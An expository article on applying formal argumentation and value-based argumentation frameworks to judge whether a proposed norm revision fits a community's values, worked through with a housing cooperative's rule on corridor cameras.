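# Using formal argumentation to check whether a norm revision fits a population's values

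## Norms, values and the question being checked

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a dispute as a set of arguments, marks which ones conflict, and works out which ones a person could reasonably accept together. One possible use is to test whether a proposed change to a community's rules fits its members' values. The community may be a block of flats or a network of software agents (programs that pursue goals on their own and deal with one another). People usually ask whether a new rule will work, and they can often measure the answer. It is harder to settle whether the rule fits the members' values, because each member holds several values and members rank them differently.

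### Norms and values

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits behaviour in a community and that members can break. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2007) quotes a dictionary definition, "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group", and adds that norms are soft constraints. A keep-out sign expresses a norm because people can walk past it, unlike a locked gate, and whoever puts up the sign has to decide what happens to those who do. In the paper's definition of a normative system, agents can choose whether to follow the norms, and the system also specifies how far agents may modify them.

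A value is something a person or community considers worth promoting, such as safety or privacy. An action or rule promotes a value when it improves the state of affairs in that respect, and demotes the value when it makes things worse. The psychologist Schwartz (2022) describes a person's values as an ordered system of priorities. Almost every action affects more than one value, so the trade-off among them guides behaviour.

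Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, distinguish norms from values in computational terms. A norm is a condition that conduct either meets or doesn't, given the facts, while a value is an objective that conduct can serve to varying degrees. In their model, norms define a region of acceptable actions. In a situation s, the agent picks the acceptable action a with the highest v(s, a), where v measures how well the action serves the value. A norm can go wrong in this model when the best action by the agent's own values lies just outside the acceptable region. Someone then has to examine the region's boundary, which is a separate task from complying with the norm.

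### Three kinds of revision

Norm revision moves that boundary by replacing a norm, or a set of norms, with a changed one. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) classify revisions by what the old and new sets forbid. They model a system M as states with transitions between them, where each path through the states is one possible course of events. Viol(M, N) is the set of paths that break at least one norm in the set N, and N′ is the new set that replaces N. Their examples come from traffic.

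- The revision is a relaxation if Viol(M, N′) is a proper subset of Viol(M, N), so that the new norms forbid less. On a road 10 km long with a limit of 15 km/h, the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes. A car that keeps to the limit needs 40. Raising the limit to 20 km/h brings the trip down to 30.
- It is a strengthening if Viol(M, N′) is a proper superset, so that the new norms forbid more. A 50 km/h limit on a road fails to keep a neighbourhood quiet, and the designer extends it to the surrounding area, until the vehicle is a kilometre away.
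- Anything else is an alteration. Where two cars meet at opposite ends of a narrowed road, the old norm lets the first go and makes the second wait, and the new norm swaps them. Neither set of violations contains the other.

Changing only the fine, say from 10,000 euros to 5, neither relaxes nor strengthens the norm, since the same paths still violate it. But Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that the lower fine can change behaviour, because more drivers will find the violation worth the fine.

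Suppose a housing cooperative forbids cameras in its shared corridors, and its members care about safety, privacy and affordability. One member proposes revising the norm to permit cameras if their owners erase the recordings after seven days. Under the old norm, any course of events that includes a corridor camera is a violation. Under the new one, a course of events is a violation only if somebody keeps a recording past the seventh day. The proposal is therefore a relaxation, meaning that it allows more than the old norm, whether or not the members have reason to want the change.

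### Why a revision can succeed and still clash with values

Suppose four households already have a camera over the door, and each camera overwrites its recordings every week. The cooperative has four violations under the ban and none once the revision takes effect, although nobody has changed their behaviour and a neighbour who minded the filming still minds it just as much. Any relaxation can have this effect, because a course of events that complied with the old norms also complies with the relaxed ones. A rise in compliance after a relaxation is therefore partly due to the change in the norms themselves.

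Efficiency is a better guide than that, but it depends on who chose the goal. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, revise speed and distance rules on a simulated highway. An evaluator outside the revision method labels each car journey good or bad, in their experiments by its CO2 emissions and travel time. The method treats a norm as a classifier that should forbid the bad journeys and allow the good ones, and searches for revisions that make fewer mistakes. Finding out whether a perfect norm exists is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, so they use a heuristic. The revised norms sort the journeys significantly more accurately than the originals, but the method does not consider what the drivers value.

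*Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, describes an earlier design with the same gap, tested on simulated city traffic. The city council has two objectives, short travel times and few accidents. A probabilistic model learns how obeying or breaking each norm affects the chance of meeting them, and a revision starts when that chance falls below a threshold such as 0.95. If the objectives are more likely to be met when cars break a norm, the mechanism suggests relaxing it. Most drivers also want few accidents. But one norm available to the council requires self-driving cars to take their routes from a central navigation service instead of their own, and the model does not account for passengers who would rather not share every trip with the city.

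The members themselves could express their values through the labels by marking which outcomes are good, but they would first have to agree on what their values imply for each outcome, which is precisely what they disagree about. The data-driven method would allow such labels, since it makes no assumption about where the labels come from.

Sileno and Zurek distinguish following a norm from endorsing it, and sketch a test for endorsement. Each agent has a minimum threshold for each value. An obligation is strongly acceptable to the agent if the required action meets every threshold, weakly acceptable if it meets only some, and strongly unacceptable if it meets none. An agent may comply with a norm that fails this test, out of habit or to avoid a fine, so a high compliance rate is weak evidence that a norm fits people's values. In *No smoking here*, Dechesne, Di Tosto and colleagues (2013)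 used simulations of anti-smoking legislation to model how a society's values affect whether people accept and obey a new norm.

### Value-norm equilibrium

In May 2026, multi-agent systems researchers Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues proposed making the fit between norms and values a goal in its own right. Their paper, *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, considers systems in which people and organisations act together with artificial agents that represent them. Such a system is in equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values, so that members can follow the norms while acting on their values. The equilibrium need not last, since members come and go and circumstances change. Near-equilibrium can be enough, and some disobedience may even be desirable. The paper lists six forms of misalignment, with examples mostly from a pandemic.

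| Where it arises | What clashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within an individual | Action and own values | Someone gets vaccinated against their religious principles |
| Between individual and society | Action and norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask |
| Between individual and society | Own values and norm | Vaccination is mandatory for someone whose values oppose it |
| Between individual and society | Own values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
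| Within society | Norm and society's values | A vaccination rule outlives the pandemic |
| Within society | Norm and actual behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

Counting violations detects the person without a mask and the passengers who ignore the rule. It can miss the conflict over mandatory vaccination if the objectors comply, and the outdated rule if people keep obeying it. A check of a revision against values has to cover these two cases, in which a norm conflicts with the values of one member or of the society.

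Ajmeri and colleagues observe that mechanisms for norm revision "are often driven only by effectiveness or norm compliance", and not by misalignment with values. This is a judgement in a short position paper, not the result of a systematic count. The traffic studies support it, though Dell'Anna is an author of both those studies and the position paper. The qualifier "often" is needed because some methods do choose norms by values. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023) presents a method for selecting the norms that best align with a society's moral values, and Montes and Sierra, in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, generate whole sets of norms with values as the target. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) defines a degree to which one norm is better aligned with a value than another. The cooperative could apply this measure directly to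 an old rule and its replacement, but the resulting number would not give a member who lost the vote a reason or anything to answer.

Ajmeri and colleagues propose a process that moves from diagnosis to a search for candidate revisions, then to deliberation and implementation. For the deliberation they name two sets of tools, argumentation and computational social choice. The latter studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The aim is to choose among the candidates through a procedure that is fair, hard to manipulate and transparent to the people affected. They also allow for keeping the norm and having members reflect on their values instead. The paper is a research agenda. It contains no algorithm for the deliberation and no experiment, and it does not specify how the two sets of tools would fit together.

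Formal argumentation has been applied to norms before, but mostly to other problems. In *Handling Norms in Multi-Agent System by Means of Formal Argumentation*, da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and colleagues (2017) discuss its use in resolving conflicts between norms, modelling legal argument and interpreting vague legal terms. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) come closer in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, where they want agents to reason about a norm through the values it is meant to serve, so that an agent can justify complying with it or breaking it. Applying the same methods to a proposed change of norm, as in the cooperative's case, is a further step.

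### Arguments, attacks and extensions

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the basic formalism. An argumentation framework is a pair (Args, attacks), where Args is a set of arguments and attacks is a relation that specifies which argument counts against which. The framework represents only an argument's relations to other arguments, not its content.

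A chain of three arguments is enough to show how it works.

- a: The members should meet on Tuesday, because the common room is free.
- b: The room isn't free on Tuesday, because the choir has booked it.
- c: The choir has cancelled its booking.

Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. (Dung calls a defended argument "acceptable" with respect to the set.) A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. The set {a} is not admissible, since b attacks a and nothing in the set attacks b. The set {b} is not admissible either, since c attacks b and nothing in the set attacks c. The admissible sets are the empty set, {c} and {a, c}.

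An extension is a set of arguments that one can accept together under a stated rule, and two such rules matter most here. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. In the chain, this is {a, c}. The grounded extension is more cautious. It is what Dung calls the least fixed point of F, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. Starting from the empty set, F(∅) = {c}, because c has no attackers. Then F({c}) = {a, c}, because c defends a by attacking b. Applying F again adds nothing, so {a, c} is also the grounded extension. Accepting these arguments means concluding that the members should meet on Tuesday. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) still uses these definitions.

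The two rules agree on the chain because it contains no infinite sequence of arguments in which each one attacks the one before. Dung proved that any framework without such a sequence has exactly one preferred extension, which is also the grounded extension. Two arguments that attack each other create such a sequence, because it can alternate between them forever. Dung's example is an old puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker, and so presumably a pacifist, but also a Republican, and so presumably not. The argument that he was a pacifist and the argument that he was not attack each other, so the framework has two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments, and its grounded extension is empty.

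Disputes over values tend to resemble the Nixon example. "Permit the cameras, for safety" and "keep them out, for privacy" attack each other, and no fact like the choir's cancelled booking settles the matter. As *Choosing the Lens* (2026) points out, a Dung-style framework has no parameter for how the person judging ranks the considerations. Value-based frameworks add an ordering of values that determines which attacks succeed.

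For the cooperative, the check needs these inputs:

- the norm in force, which forbids cameras in shared corridors, and the proposed revision, which permits them if their owners erase the recordings after seven days;
- the values at stake, here safety, privacy and affordability;
- an ordering of those values by importance for each member, or for each group of members who share one;
- the arguments for and against the revision, with the value that each promotes and the attacks between them;
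- a rule of acceptance, such as the grounded or the preferred extension;
- a rule for combining the results into one, since the members' orderings will differ.

The output is a verdict on the revision under each ordering, with the arguments that decided it, and a collective verdict for the cooperative.

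## Turning a proposed revision into arguments for and against it

The cooperative could ask its members for arguments, and would probably hear the main ones that way. Modelling the revision's consequences makes the search more systematic. The modeller sets out the possible courses of events and marks which values each step promotes or demotes. Each mark yields an argument for or against the choice that leads to that step. The model can reveal arguments that nobody has raised, and critics can dispute specific parts of it.

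### A model of consequences

Much of this work uses the action-based alternating transition system with values, or AATS+V. Wooldridge and van der Hoek introduced the basic system in 2005, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon added the values two years later. In the definition that Bench-Capon and Modgil use, it consists of:

- a set of states Q, including an initial state q₀, where each state settles which of a list of propositions are true;
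- a set of agents, each with its own actions, and a rule specifying the states in which each action is possible;
- joint actions, each consisting of one action by every agent at the same moment;
- a transition function τ, where τ(q, j) is the state that results when the agents perform the joint action j in state q;
- a set of values V and a labelling function δ, where δ(q, q′, v) is + if the move from q to q′ promotes the value v, − if it demotes v, and = if it does neither.

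The model needs joint actions because an agent rarely controls the outcome alone. Bench-Capon, in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, describes two trains running in opposite directions that share a narrow tunnel. Entering the tunnel is safe or disastrous depending on what the other driver does. "Joint" means only that the agents act at the same time, and they may be working against each other.

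The labels apply to moves between states rather than to the states themselves. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *States, goals and values*, point out that ending up with $100 promotes wealth only for someone who started with less. A norm revision is also a change from a starting point, so its effect on privacy depends on how private the corridors are now.

### From labels to arguments

An argumentation scheme is a template for a common kind of argument. In *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney treat a case for an action as presumptive, meaning it stands until someone challenges it successfully. Their scheme is roughly this: in circumstances R, the agent should do A, because A leads to circumstances S, which achieve the goal G and so promote the value V. In the negative version, the agent should not do A, because A would demote V. The scheme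 separates goals from values. For the cooperative, fewer break-ins would be a goal, and safety is the value that makes that goal worth having.

The first formal version of the scheme covered only the next state. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon removed this limit by listing twelve reasons for and against taking part in a joint action. Six of them show the pattern, and in these φ is a proposition whose truth serves the value v.

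| Reason to act | Reason not to act |
|---|---|
| The action makes φ true and so promotes v | The action makes φ false and so demotes v |
| The action enables φ to become true at the next step | The action creates a risk of losing φ at the next step |
| Performing the action promotes v in itself | Performing the action demotes v in itself |

Their example comes from chess. A player can force a draw at once, or make a safe move that keeps the draw available and gives the opponent a chance to blunder. A player who looks only one step ahead sees that the safe move takes time, but one who looks two steps ahead sees that it also makes a win possible without any risk. Many effects of a norm are delayed in this way. For example, permitting cameras doesn't itself stop burglars, but it allows households to install them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that the reasons differ in strength, since a risk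 to a value counts for less than a certain and permanent loss.

Anyone who disagrees with an argument of this kind can raise a critical question. *States, goals and values* lists seventeen and divides them by the stage of reasoning they challenge:

- Eight concern the model. They include whether the action would have the stated consequences and whether the goal really promotes the value.
- Two concern the facts, namely whether the present circumstances are as described and whether the other agents will do their part.
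- Seven concern the choice. A critic may know of another way to promote the same value, or may object that the action demotes a different one.

Evidence can settle most disputes about facts and consequences, while disputes about the choice usually depend on how the person judging ranks the values. Disputes about whether an outcome promotes a value at all are harder to classify. One member may think a camera over a neighbour's door demotes privacy, and another may think a shared corridor was never private. The 2016 paper therefore replaces the fixed labels with explicit rules for when a change promotes a value, and each agent can hold its own version. The two members can then argue about the rule instead of unknowingly working from different models.

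Atkinson and Bench-Capon also describe an objection that no ranking of values can override. If the law prohibited filming in shared corridors, a member could cite it to undercut any argument for cameras, however highly the others ranked safety. They doubt whether it is always desirable to exempt a consideration from value preferences in this way.

### Reading arguments off a policy model

In *Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues apply the method to a proposal for speed cameras on British roads. They extend their model in stages to accommodate imagined responses to a government consultation. At first the only agents are the government and the motorists, and the only value is life. In this version, cameras make motorists slow down, and fewer people die. Some respondents doubt that slower driving saves lives, so the next version includes a third agent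 called "nature", which stands for whatever the other two can't control. Later responses add compliance with the law, the public budget and civil liberties as values, and driver education as an alternative to cameras.

| Government's choice | What follows | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install cameras | Motorists slow down and deaths fall | Life, compliance | Civil liberties |
| Install cameras | Motorists slow down but deaths don't fall | Compliance | Civil liberties |
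| Install cameras | Motorists keep speeding and pay fines | Budget | Civil liberties |
| Educate drivers | Motorists slow down and deaths fall | Life, compliance | Budget |
| Educate drivers | Motorists keep speeding but deaths fall | Life | Budget |

Grouping the labels by choice and value gives seven arguments, five in favour of one of the measures and two against. Atkinson and colleagues mark three of them as new, including the argument for installing cameras because the fines would raise money.

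The outcomes also show what each argument depends on. Cameras demote civil liberties whatever motorists do, but they save lives only if motorists slow down and slower driving prevents deaths. The analyst can't settle those two conditions from the model, and has to look at accident statistics, pilot studies or the experience of other countries, or else openly adopt an assumption. Members of the public can also challenge the reasoning through Parmenides, a web tool that shows them a proposal and asks yes-or-no questions about each part of its justification. Their answers raise critical questions without their needing to know the scheme.

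### The ant and the grasshopper

The speed-camera model concerns a single government decision. Bench-Capon and Modgil use the same kind of model to justify norms and then to revise one. Their society comes from Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, who can each work or play every summer. Working is unpleasant and takes the whole summer, but it produces more food than a winter requires. The worker feasts on the surplus when the winter ends. Playing is pleasant but produces no food. If one works and the other plays, the player has to ask for food. The worker can give it and forgo the feast, or refuse and let the other starve.

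The model initially gives each insect two values, life and pleasure. In summer, an insect considers four arguments. It should play, because playing is pleasant, and it should not work, because working is unpleasant. But it should work, because this enables the feast, and it should not play, because playing puts its life at risk. An insect that ranks life above pleasure will normally work. An insect that plays can survive only if the other has worked and is willing to share.

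The society's first norm forbids playing. If both insects comply, the cycle of work and feasting can continue indefinitely, but either may be tempted to play and hope for help. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite simulations in which norms collapse unless agents punish both violators and those who fail to punish violators. The society therefore adopts a second norm that forbids giving food, so that anyone who plays through the summer starves.

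The second norm, the ban on giving food, is hard to justify with the values of life and pleasure alone. An ant that refuses food to keep its feast puts its own pleasure above the grasshopper's life, which looks selfish. Bench-Capon and Modgil add justice as a value and treat the refusal as promoting it, because the grasshopper chose not to work and now wants to live off somebody who did. A society that ranks justice above the offender's life can then defend the ban. They also add mercy, which giving food promotes. If a society ranks mercy above justice, it would rather give the food, as in the parable of the Prodigal Son, where a father takes back a son who has wasted his inheritance.

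The proposed revision replaces the ban on giving food with two norms. Food may be given only once, and the first request for it must be met.

Repealing the ban outright would also allow mercy, but it would invite exploitation. A merciful ant would feed the grasshopper every winter. As long as the ant worked, playing would no longer put the grasshopper's life at risk, so the strongest argument against playing would disappear. The ant would lose its feast year after year. If it responded by playing too, neither would have any food in winter.

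Under the revised norms, the ant must meet the grasshopper's first request, which gives mercy some weight, but may not give a second time. From the next summer on, the grasshopper again risks its life by playing, so the norm against playing is as well protected as before. In the terms of Dell'Anna and colleagues, allowing a single gift is a relaxation of the ban. Adding the duty to meet the first request makes the whole change an alteration, because refusing that request used to comply with the norms and now violates them.

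The revision also requires an extra term in the model's states to record past violations, as Bench-Capon and Modgil note. The original states record only who is alive, who has food and what season it is, so they don't distinguish a first request from a fifth. A modeller who tests a new norm with the old states may be unable to express that norm.

The arguments depend heavily on the labels. In a shorter paper on the same fable, *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil consider what happens if the ant enjoyed the grasshopper's singing all summer. Giving food is then payment for a service, so the same step in the model now promotes justice instead of demoting it. A modeller who wanted to defend a particular norm could probably find a label to suit it. Bench-Capon and Modgil defend their use of justice on the grounds that everyone could adopt it and that it prevents freeloading.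 These reasons come from moral argument outside the transition system, and a member who rejects them can reject the label too.

### From single choices to standing rules

An argument about an action concerns one choice, but a norm governs many choices by many agents, some of whom will break it. Bench-Capon describes several ways to represent a norm in a transition system. The simplest is to delete the transitions that the norm prohibits, which shows what would happen if everybody complied. To allow for violations, the modeller keeps those transitions and adds an agent who imposes sanctions, with new states for what happens afterwards. The modeller can also add compliance as a value, since some people obey a rule just because it is the rule.

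The sanctions need modelling because they serve different purposes. A library fine can suit both sides, since the reader keeps the book longer and the library gets the money. A parking fine may compensate the authority but annoy the driver. When a violation could be disastrous, as in the train tunnel, no payment can make up for it, so the sanction has to deter. Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. Bench-Capon reasons that if drivers expect to be caught half the time, the fine may have to be twice as large to have the same expected cost.

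Norms usually forbid actions even when the aim is to prevent an outcome. According to Bench-Capon, this is because agents can't tell what their actions will lead to when combined with everyone else's. One person crossing a lawn does no harm, but hundreds wear it away, so a norm forbids everyone to cross it. Such a norm can forbid many harmless acts, and a revision may be an attempt to permit some of them.

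To check a revision, the modeller can build two versions of the model with the same initial state, one with the old norm and its sanctions and one with the new ones. The modeller then compares the courses of events that the agents are likely to follow in each, including violations, and draws the arguments from the differences. Oren's *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning* offers a framework with a similar purpose. It represents obligations, prohibitions, permissions and violations within a transition system, and its arguments support preferences over executions of the system, which are complete courses of events.

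For the cooperative, the comparison shows that breaches of the revised norm would be harder to detect than breaches of the ban, which isn't obvious from the wording of the two norms. Anyone walking down a corridor can see a forbidden camera, but not whether its owner has erased last week's recordings. If the cooperative had only one chance in ten of discovering an overdue recording, it would need a fine ten times as large to keep the expected cost of a breach the same. The comparison also has to start from how people behave under the ban. If four households already film despite it, adopting the revision would change the corridors less than either side might suppose.

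### Choosing plans with defeasible rules

*Practical reasoning using values* (Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues, 2019) uses argumentation at a different point, to determine whether an action is possible. It then uses values to rank the available plans. The arguments come from defeasible logic programming, in which a rule gives a reason to believe something unless a counterargument defeats it.

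Their example is water policy in a farming region. The policymaker cares about economic development, environmental protection and workers' well-being, and measures them by whether farmers' incomes are high, water quality is good and wages are high. Each of the three available actions has preconditions, effects and a list of values it promotes:

- Subsidising fertiliser requires low incomes, low wages and high crop prices. It raises incomes and wages but spoils the water, and it promotes economic development and workers' well-being.
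- Controlling the use of fertiliser requires poor water quality and supervised application. It makes the water good and promotes environmental protection.
- Modernising irrigation requires low incomes, a dry climate and good water. It raises incomes and promotes economic development.

The policymaker starts with low incomes and wages, high crop prices and no information about the water. The policymaker can subsidise fertiliser immediately, but can then control its use only if somebody supervises its application. The evidence on supervision conflicts. Inspectors visit the farms every month in a region of low rainfall, which suggests there is supervision, but the region also spends little on training farmers, which suggests there isn't. The argument from inspections wins because it uses more specific information. The policymaker can therefore take both steps, and all three indicators end up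 satisfactory.

Teze and colleagues need an ordering of values to compare plans, but it can leave some pairs unranked. They arrange the values in a tree that runs from general to specific. General well-being divides into environmental protection and social well-being, and social well-being divides into economic development and workers' well-being. People state preferences only between values that share a parent. If they rank environmental protection above social well-being, it also ranks above economic development and workers' well-being, so one stated preference yields three rankings.

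In the example, the policymaker ranks environmental protection above economic development and compares the two-step plan with modernising irrigation. The two-step plan wins under a criterion that requires a plan to match or outrank every value the other plan promotes. The paper attributes this result to a different criterion, but by the paper's own definitions that criterion favours modernising irrigation, because nobody has ranked workers' well-being against economic development. Modernising irrigation may also not be available, since it requires good water and the policymaker doesn't know that the water is good.

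### What each method needs from the modeller

A transition system requires a label for every value on every transition, and the number of transitions grows quickly. Atkinson and colleagues warn that n propositions can produce 2ⁿ states. Joint actions also grow exponentially, so twenty households with two options each have 2²⁰ joint actions, more than a million. Modellers keep the numbers down by grouping agents, as Atkinson and colleagues do when they treat all motorists as one. That shortcut is risky for the cooperative, because a model with a single agent for all the households can't distinguish a family that owns a camera from the neighbour it films.

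Defeasible logic programming needs less of this. The modeller writes rules, describes each action once and leaves unknown facts unspecified. But Teze and colleagues list only the values each action promotes. The fertiliser subsidy spoils the water, yet this damage doesn't count against the plan in their ranking. A check on a norm revision depends heavily on such harms, because the people who object to a new norm are usually those who expect to lose something by it. The method also does not yet cover sanctions, norms that restrict what agents may do, or events outside the agent's control, which Teze and colleagues leave to future work.

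A transition system therefore suits the check better, if it stays small. Defeasible rules could still help with the factual disputes inside it, such as whether camera owners can be trusted to erase their recordings.

### The cooperative's four arguments

A small transition system is enough for the cooperative. Each state records whether break-ins are common, whether cameras film the corridors and whether the monthly fee has gone up. The cooperative can keep the ban or adopt the revision, households can install cameras or not, and burglars may or may not stay away. The new norm also needs enforcement, so suppose that the cooperative would hire a contractor to check that owners erase their recordings after seven days. The model then yields three arguments about the decision, and a member supplies a reply to one of them:

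- **A:** The cooperative should adopt the revision, because cameras would deter burglars and so promote safety.
- **B:** The cooperative should reject the revision, because cameras would record when people come and go, which demotes privacy.
- **C:** The cooperative should reject the revision, because the contractor's checks would raise the monthly fee, which demotes affordability.
- **D:** The fee would not rise, because a grant covers the cost of the checks.

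Arguments A and B follow the pattern of the speed-camera arguments about life and civil liberties. C and D have no direct counterpart in that model, because its budget objection applies to driver education, not to cameras.

A is the most open of the four arguments to critical questions. It assumes that break-ins are common, that the revision would lead more households to install cameras, and that burglars would notice. A critic could also propose better locks, which might promote safety without filming anybody. B needs fewer assumptions, but it also fails if the revision doesn't lead any household to install a camera.

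A supports the opposite decision from B and C, so A and B attack each other, as do A and C. Atkinson and colleagues draw this kind of attack only from the argument against a measure to the argument for it. Mutual attacks fit the cooperative's case better, because the members can't both adopt the revision and reject it. D attacks C because it contradicts C's premise that fees will rise. C doesn't attack D, because nothing in C bears on whether the grant exists.

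## Testing a revision against one ordering of values

Dung's framework cannot decide between the cooperative's arguments about safety and privacy. A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) decides between them for one person at a time, using that person's ranking of safety, privacy and affordability. Bench-Capon introduced the idea in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) and developed it in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003).

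### When an attack succeeds

In the 2003 definition, a VAF has five parts:

- a finite set of arguments;
- a relation specifying which argument attacks which, where no argument attacks itself;
- a set of values V;
- a function val that gives each argument x the value val(x) that it promotes or defends;
- a set of audiences, each of which is an ordering of V by importance.

The word "audience" comes from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument's strength depends on the people it addresses. Here an audience can be one member of the cooperative or a group of members who share a ranking. Giving each argument exactly one value is a simplification that some later frameworks drop.

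An argument x defeats an argument y for an audience if x attacks y and the audience does not rank val(y) above val(x). An attack fails only when the attacked argument promotes a value the audience ranks higher, so it succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or if the audience has no preference between their values.

Argument D, that a grant covers the cost of the checks, is a claim of fact and promotes none of the three values. Bench-Capon treats fact as an extra value that every audience ranks first, because "to deny facts is to depart from rational argument". Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, call this value truth and give the same reason, to prevent wishful thinking. A member who cares most about affordability can question whether the grant exists, but can't dismiss D by saying that affordability matters more.

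### Finding what an audience accepts

Once the failed attacks are gone, what remains is an ordinary argumentation framework. If it has no cycles, a short procedure finds the accepted arguments:

1. Accept every argument that nothing defeats.
2. Remove every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
3. Repeat both steps with the remaining arguments until none are left.

Bench-Capon proves that an audience has exactly one preferred extension if every cycle of attacks contains at least two values. Somewhere in each cycle, an argument with the cycle's lowest-ranked value attacks an argument with a higher-ranked one. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. With no cycles left, the preferred and grounded extensions coincide, as they did for the Tuesday meeting, so the cooperative doesn't have to choose between the two rules of acceptance.

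The proof assumes that the audience has ranked all the values. If a member has never ranked safety against privacy, A and B defeat each other, and the stand-off returns.

The condition on cycles can fail too. Suppose someone objects that a leaked recording would show burglars which flats are empty. This objection promotes safety, as A does, but supports the opposite decision, so the two arguments attack each other and no ranking of values puts one above the other. Bench-Capon regards such a cycle as a sign of flawed reasoning and wants people to resolve it before the value-based argument starts. That is hard to do in a dispute over a norm, because people often disagree about which option is safer. Evidence about burglaries and leaks might resolve this disagreement, but it wouldn't help if people disagreed about what counts as safety.

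### The camera decision under six orderings

In the cooperative's framework, argument A supports adopting the revision, while B and C support rejecting it. There are cycles between A and B and between A and C, but each cycle contains two values, so each full ranking of the values gives exactly one answer.

This example leaves out the grant for now and uses a member who ranks affordability first, safety second and privacy third. Affordability outranks safety, so the argument about fees, C, defeats A, and A's attack on C fails. Safety outranks privacy, so A defeats B, and B's attack on A fails. Nothing defeats C, so the member accepts it and drops A. A was B's only opponent, so the member also accepts B, despite ranking privacy last. The result is {B, C}, so the member rejects the revision.

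When the grant is added, D defeats C, C still defeats A, and A still defeats B. The member accepts D and rejects C. This leaves A undefeated, so the member accepts A and rejects B. The accepted set is {A, D}, and the member supports the revision.

The same procedure gives an answer for all six orderings.

| Ordering, most important value first | Accepted without D | Accepted with D |
|---|---|---|
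| Safety, privacy, affordability | A | A, D |
| Safety, affordability, privacy | A | A, D |
| Affordability, safety, privacy | B, C | A, D |
| Affordability, privacy, safety | B, C | B, D |
| Privacy, safety, affordability | B, C | B, D |
| Privacy, affordability, safety | B, C | B, D |

Without the grant, A is acceptable under two of the six orderings, those that put safety first. With the grant, it is acceptable under the three that rank safety above privacy. The member in the third row changes sides even though their values stay the same. Members in the last three rows lose one objection, but the privacy argument alone keeps them opposed. The cooperative can therefore tell in advance whose decision depends on the grant.

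The decision can also depend on how certain the grant is. If another member has heard that the council withdrew it, that claim and D attack each other. Both are claims of fact, so they form a cycle within one value. The member in the third row now has two preferred extensions, one for each version of the facts, and supports the revision in only one of them. The other five orderings give the same decision either way. Bench-Capon points out that a person who wants to resist an argument can choose to believe whichever uncertain fact suits them, and recommends settling such disputes first, which here would take one call to the council.

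A ranking can also change with circumstances. In *From Contexts to Values*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) note that a safety argument may defeat a cost argument during an incident but not during routine planning. In *CAVA*, McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues attach priorities to contexts, so that the priorities for a specific situation override the general ones. Their example is an automatic garden sprinkler that normally ranks keeping the garden watered above saving water, but whose priorities can change with the weather. The cooperative's members might well put safety first in the week after a burglary. But the revision would stay in force much longer, so they need to rank the values for ordinary weeks too.

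### Subjective and objective acceptance

An argument is subjectively acceptable if at least one possible audience accepts it, and objectively acceptable if every possible audience does. Bench-Capon calls an argument indefensible if no audience accepts it. In the cooperative's case, C becomes indefensible once the grant is certain.

Either notion could define "the revision fits the values", but subjective acceptance is too weak. Without the grant, A, B and C are all subjectively acceptable, so adopting the revision and rejecting it would both fit. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) shows that every argument is subjectively acceptable when each has a value of its own, because some possible audience ranks that value first, even if no real member of the population does.

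Subjective acceptance also does not reflect how many orderings support an argument. Kim and colleagues give the example of a city development project in which arguments a and b concern sustainability, c and d economics, and e and f traffic. Argument a attacks d and e, b attacks a, c attacks d, d attacks b, and f attacks c. All six arguments are subjectively acceptable, but only one of the six possible orderings of the values supports a, while the other five support b.

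Objective acceptance is too strict a test for most contested revisions. When each argument has its own value, any argument with an attacker fails, because some audience ranks the attacker's value first. The case for the status quo usually fails too, so a revision's failure is not a reason to keep the old norm. In the cooperative, for example, B is no more objectively acceptable than A. An argument without attackers passes automatically, so a revision can pass because nobody has thought of the objections yet.

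An argument that has attackers can still be objectively acceptable if its supporters answer the objections in terms of the critics' own values. In an example Bench-Capon discusses, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic. The argument that he may do this to save his life promotes life. The objection that he is violating Carla's property rights promotes property, and so does the reply that he will compensate her. An audience that ranks life first can disregard the objection, while one that ranks property first has to accept the reply, which defeats it. Both conclude that Hal may take the insulin.

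The cooperative could similarly amend its revision by also requiring owners to mask everything in the picture beyond their own doorstep. A supporter could then reply to B that the cameras would not record the neighbours. This reply promotes privacy, so it defeats B under every ordering. If the grant is also in place, all six orderings support A. The amendment might weaken A, since a camera that records only a doorstep may deter fewer burglars, but members can investigate that without agreeing on how to rank their values.

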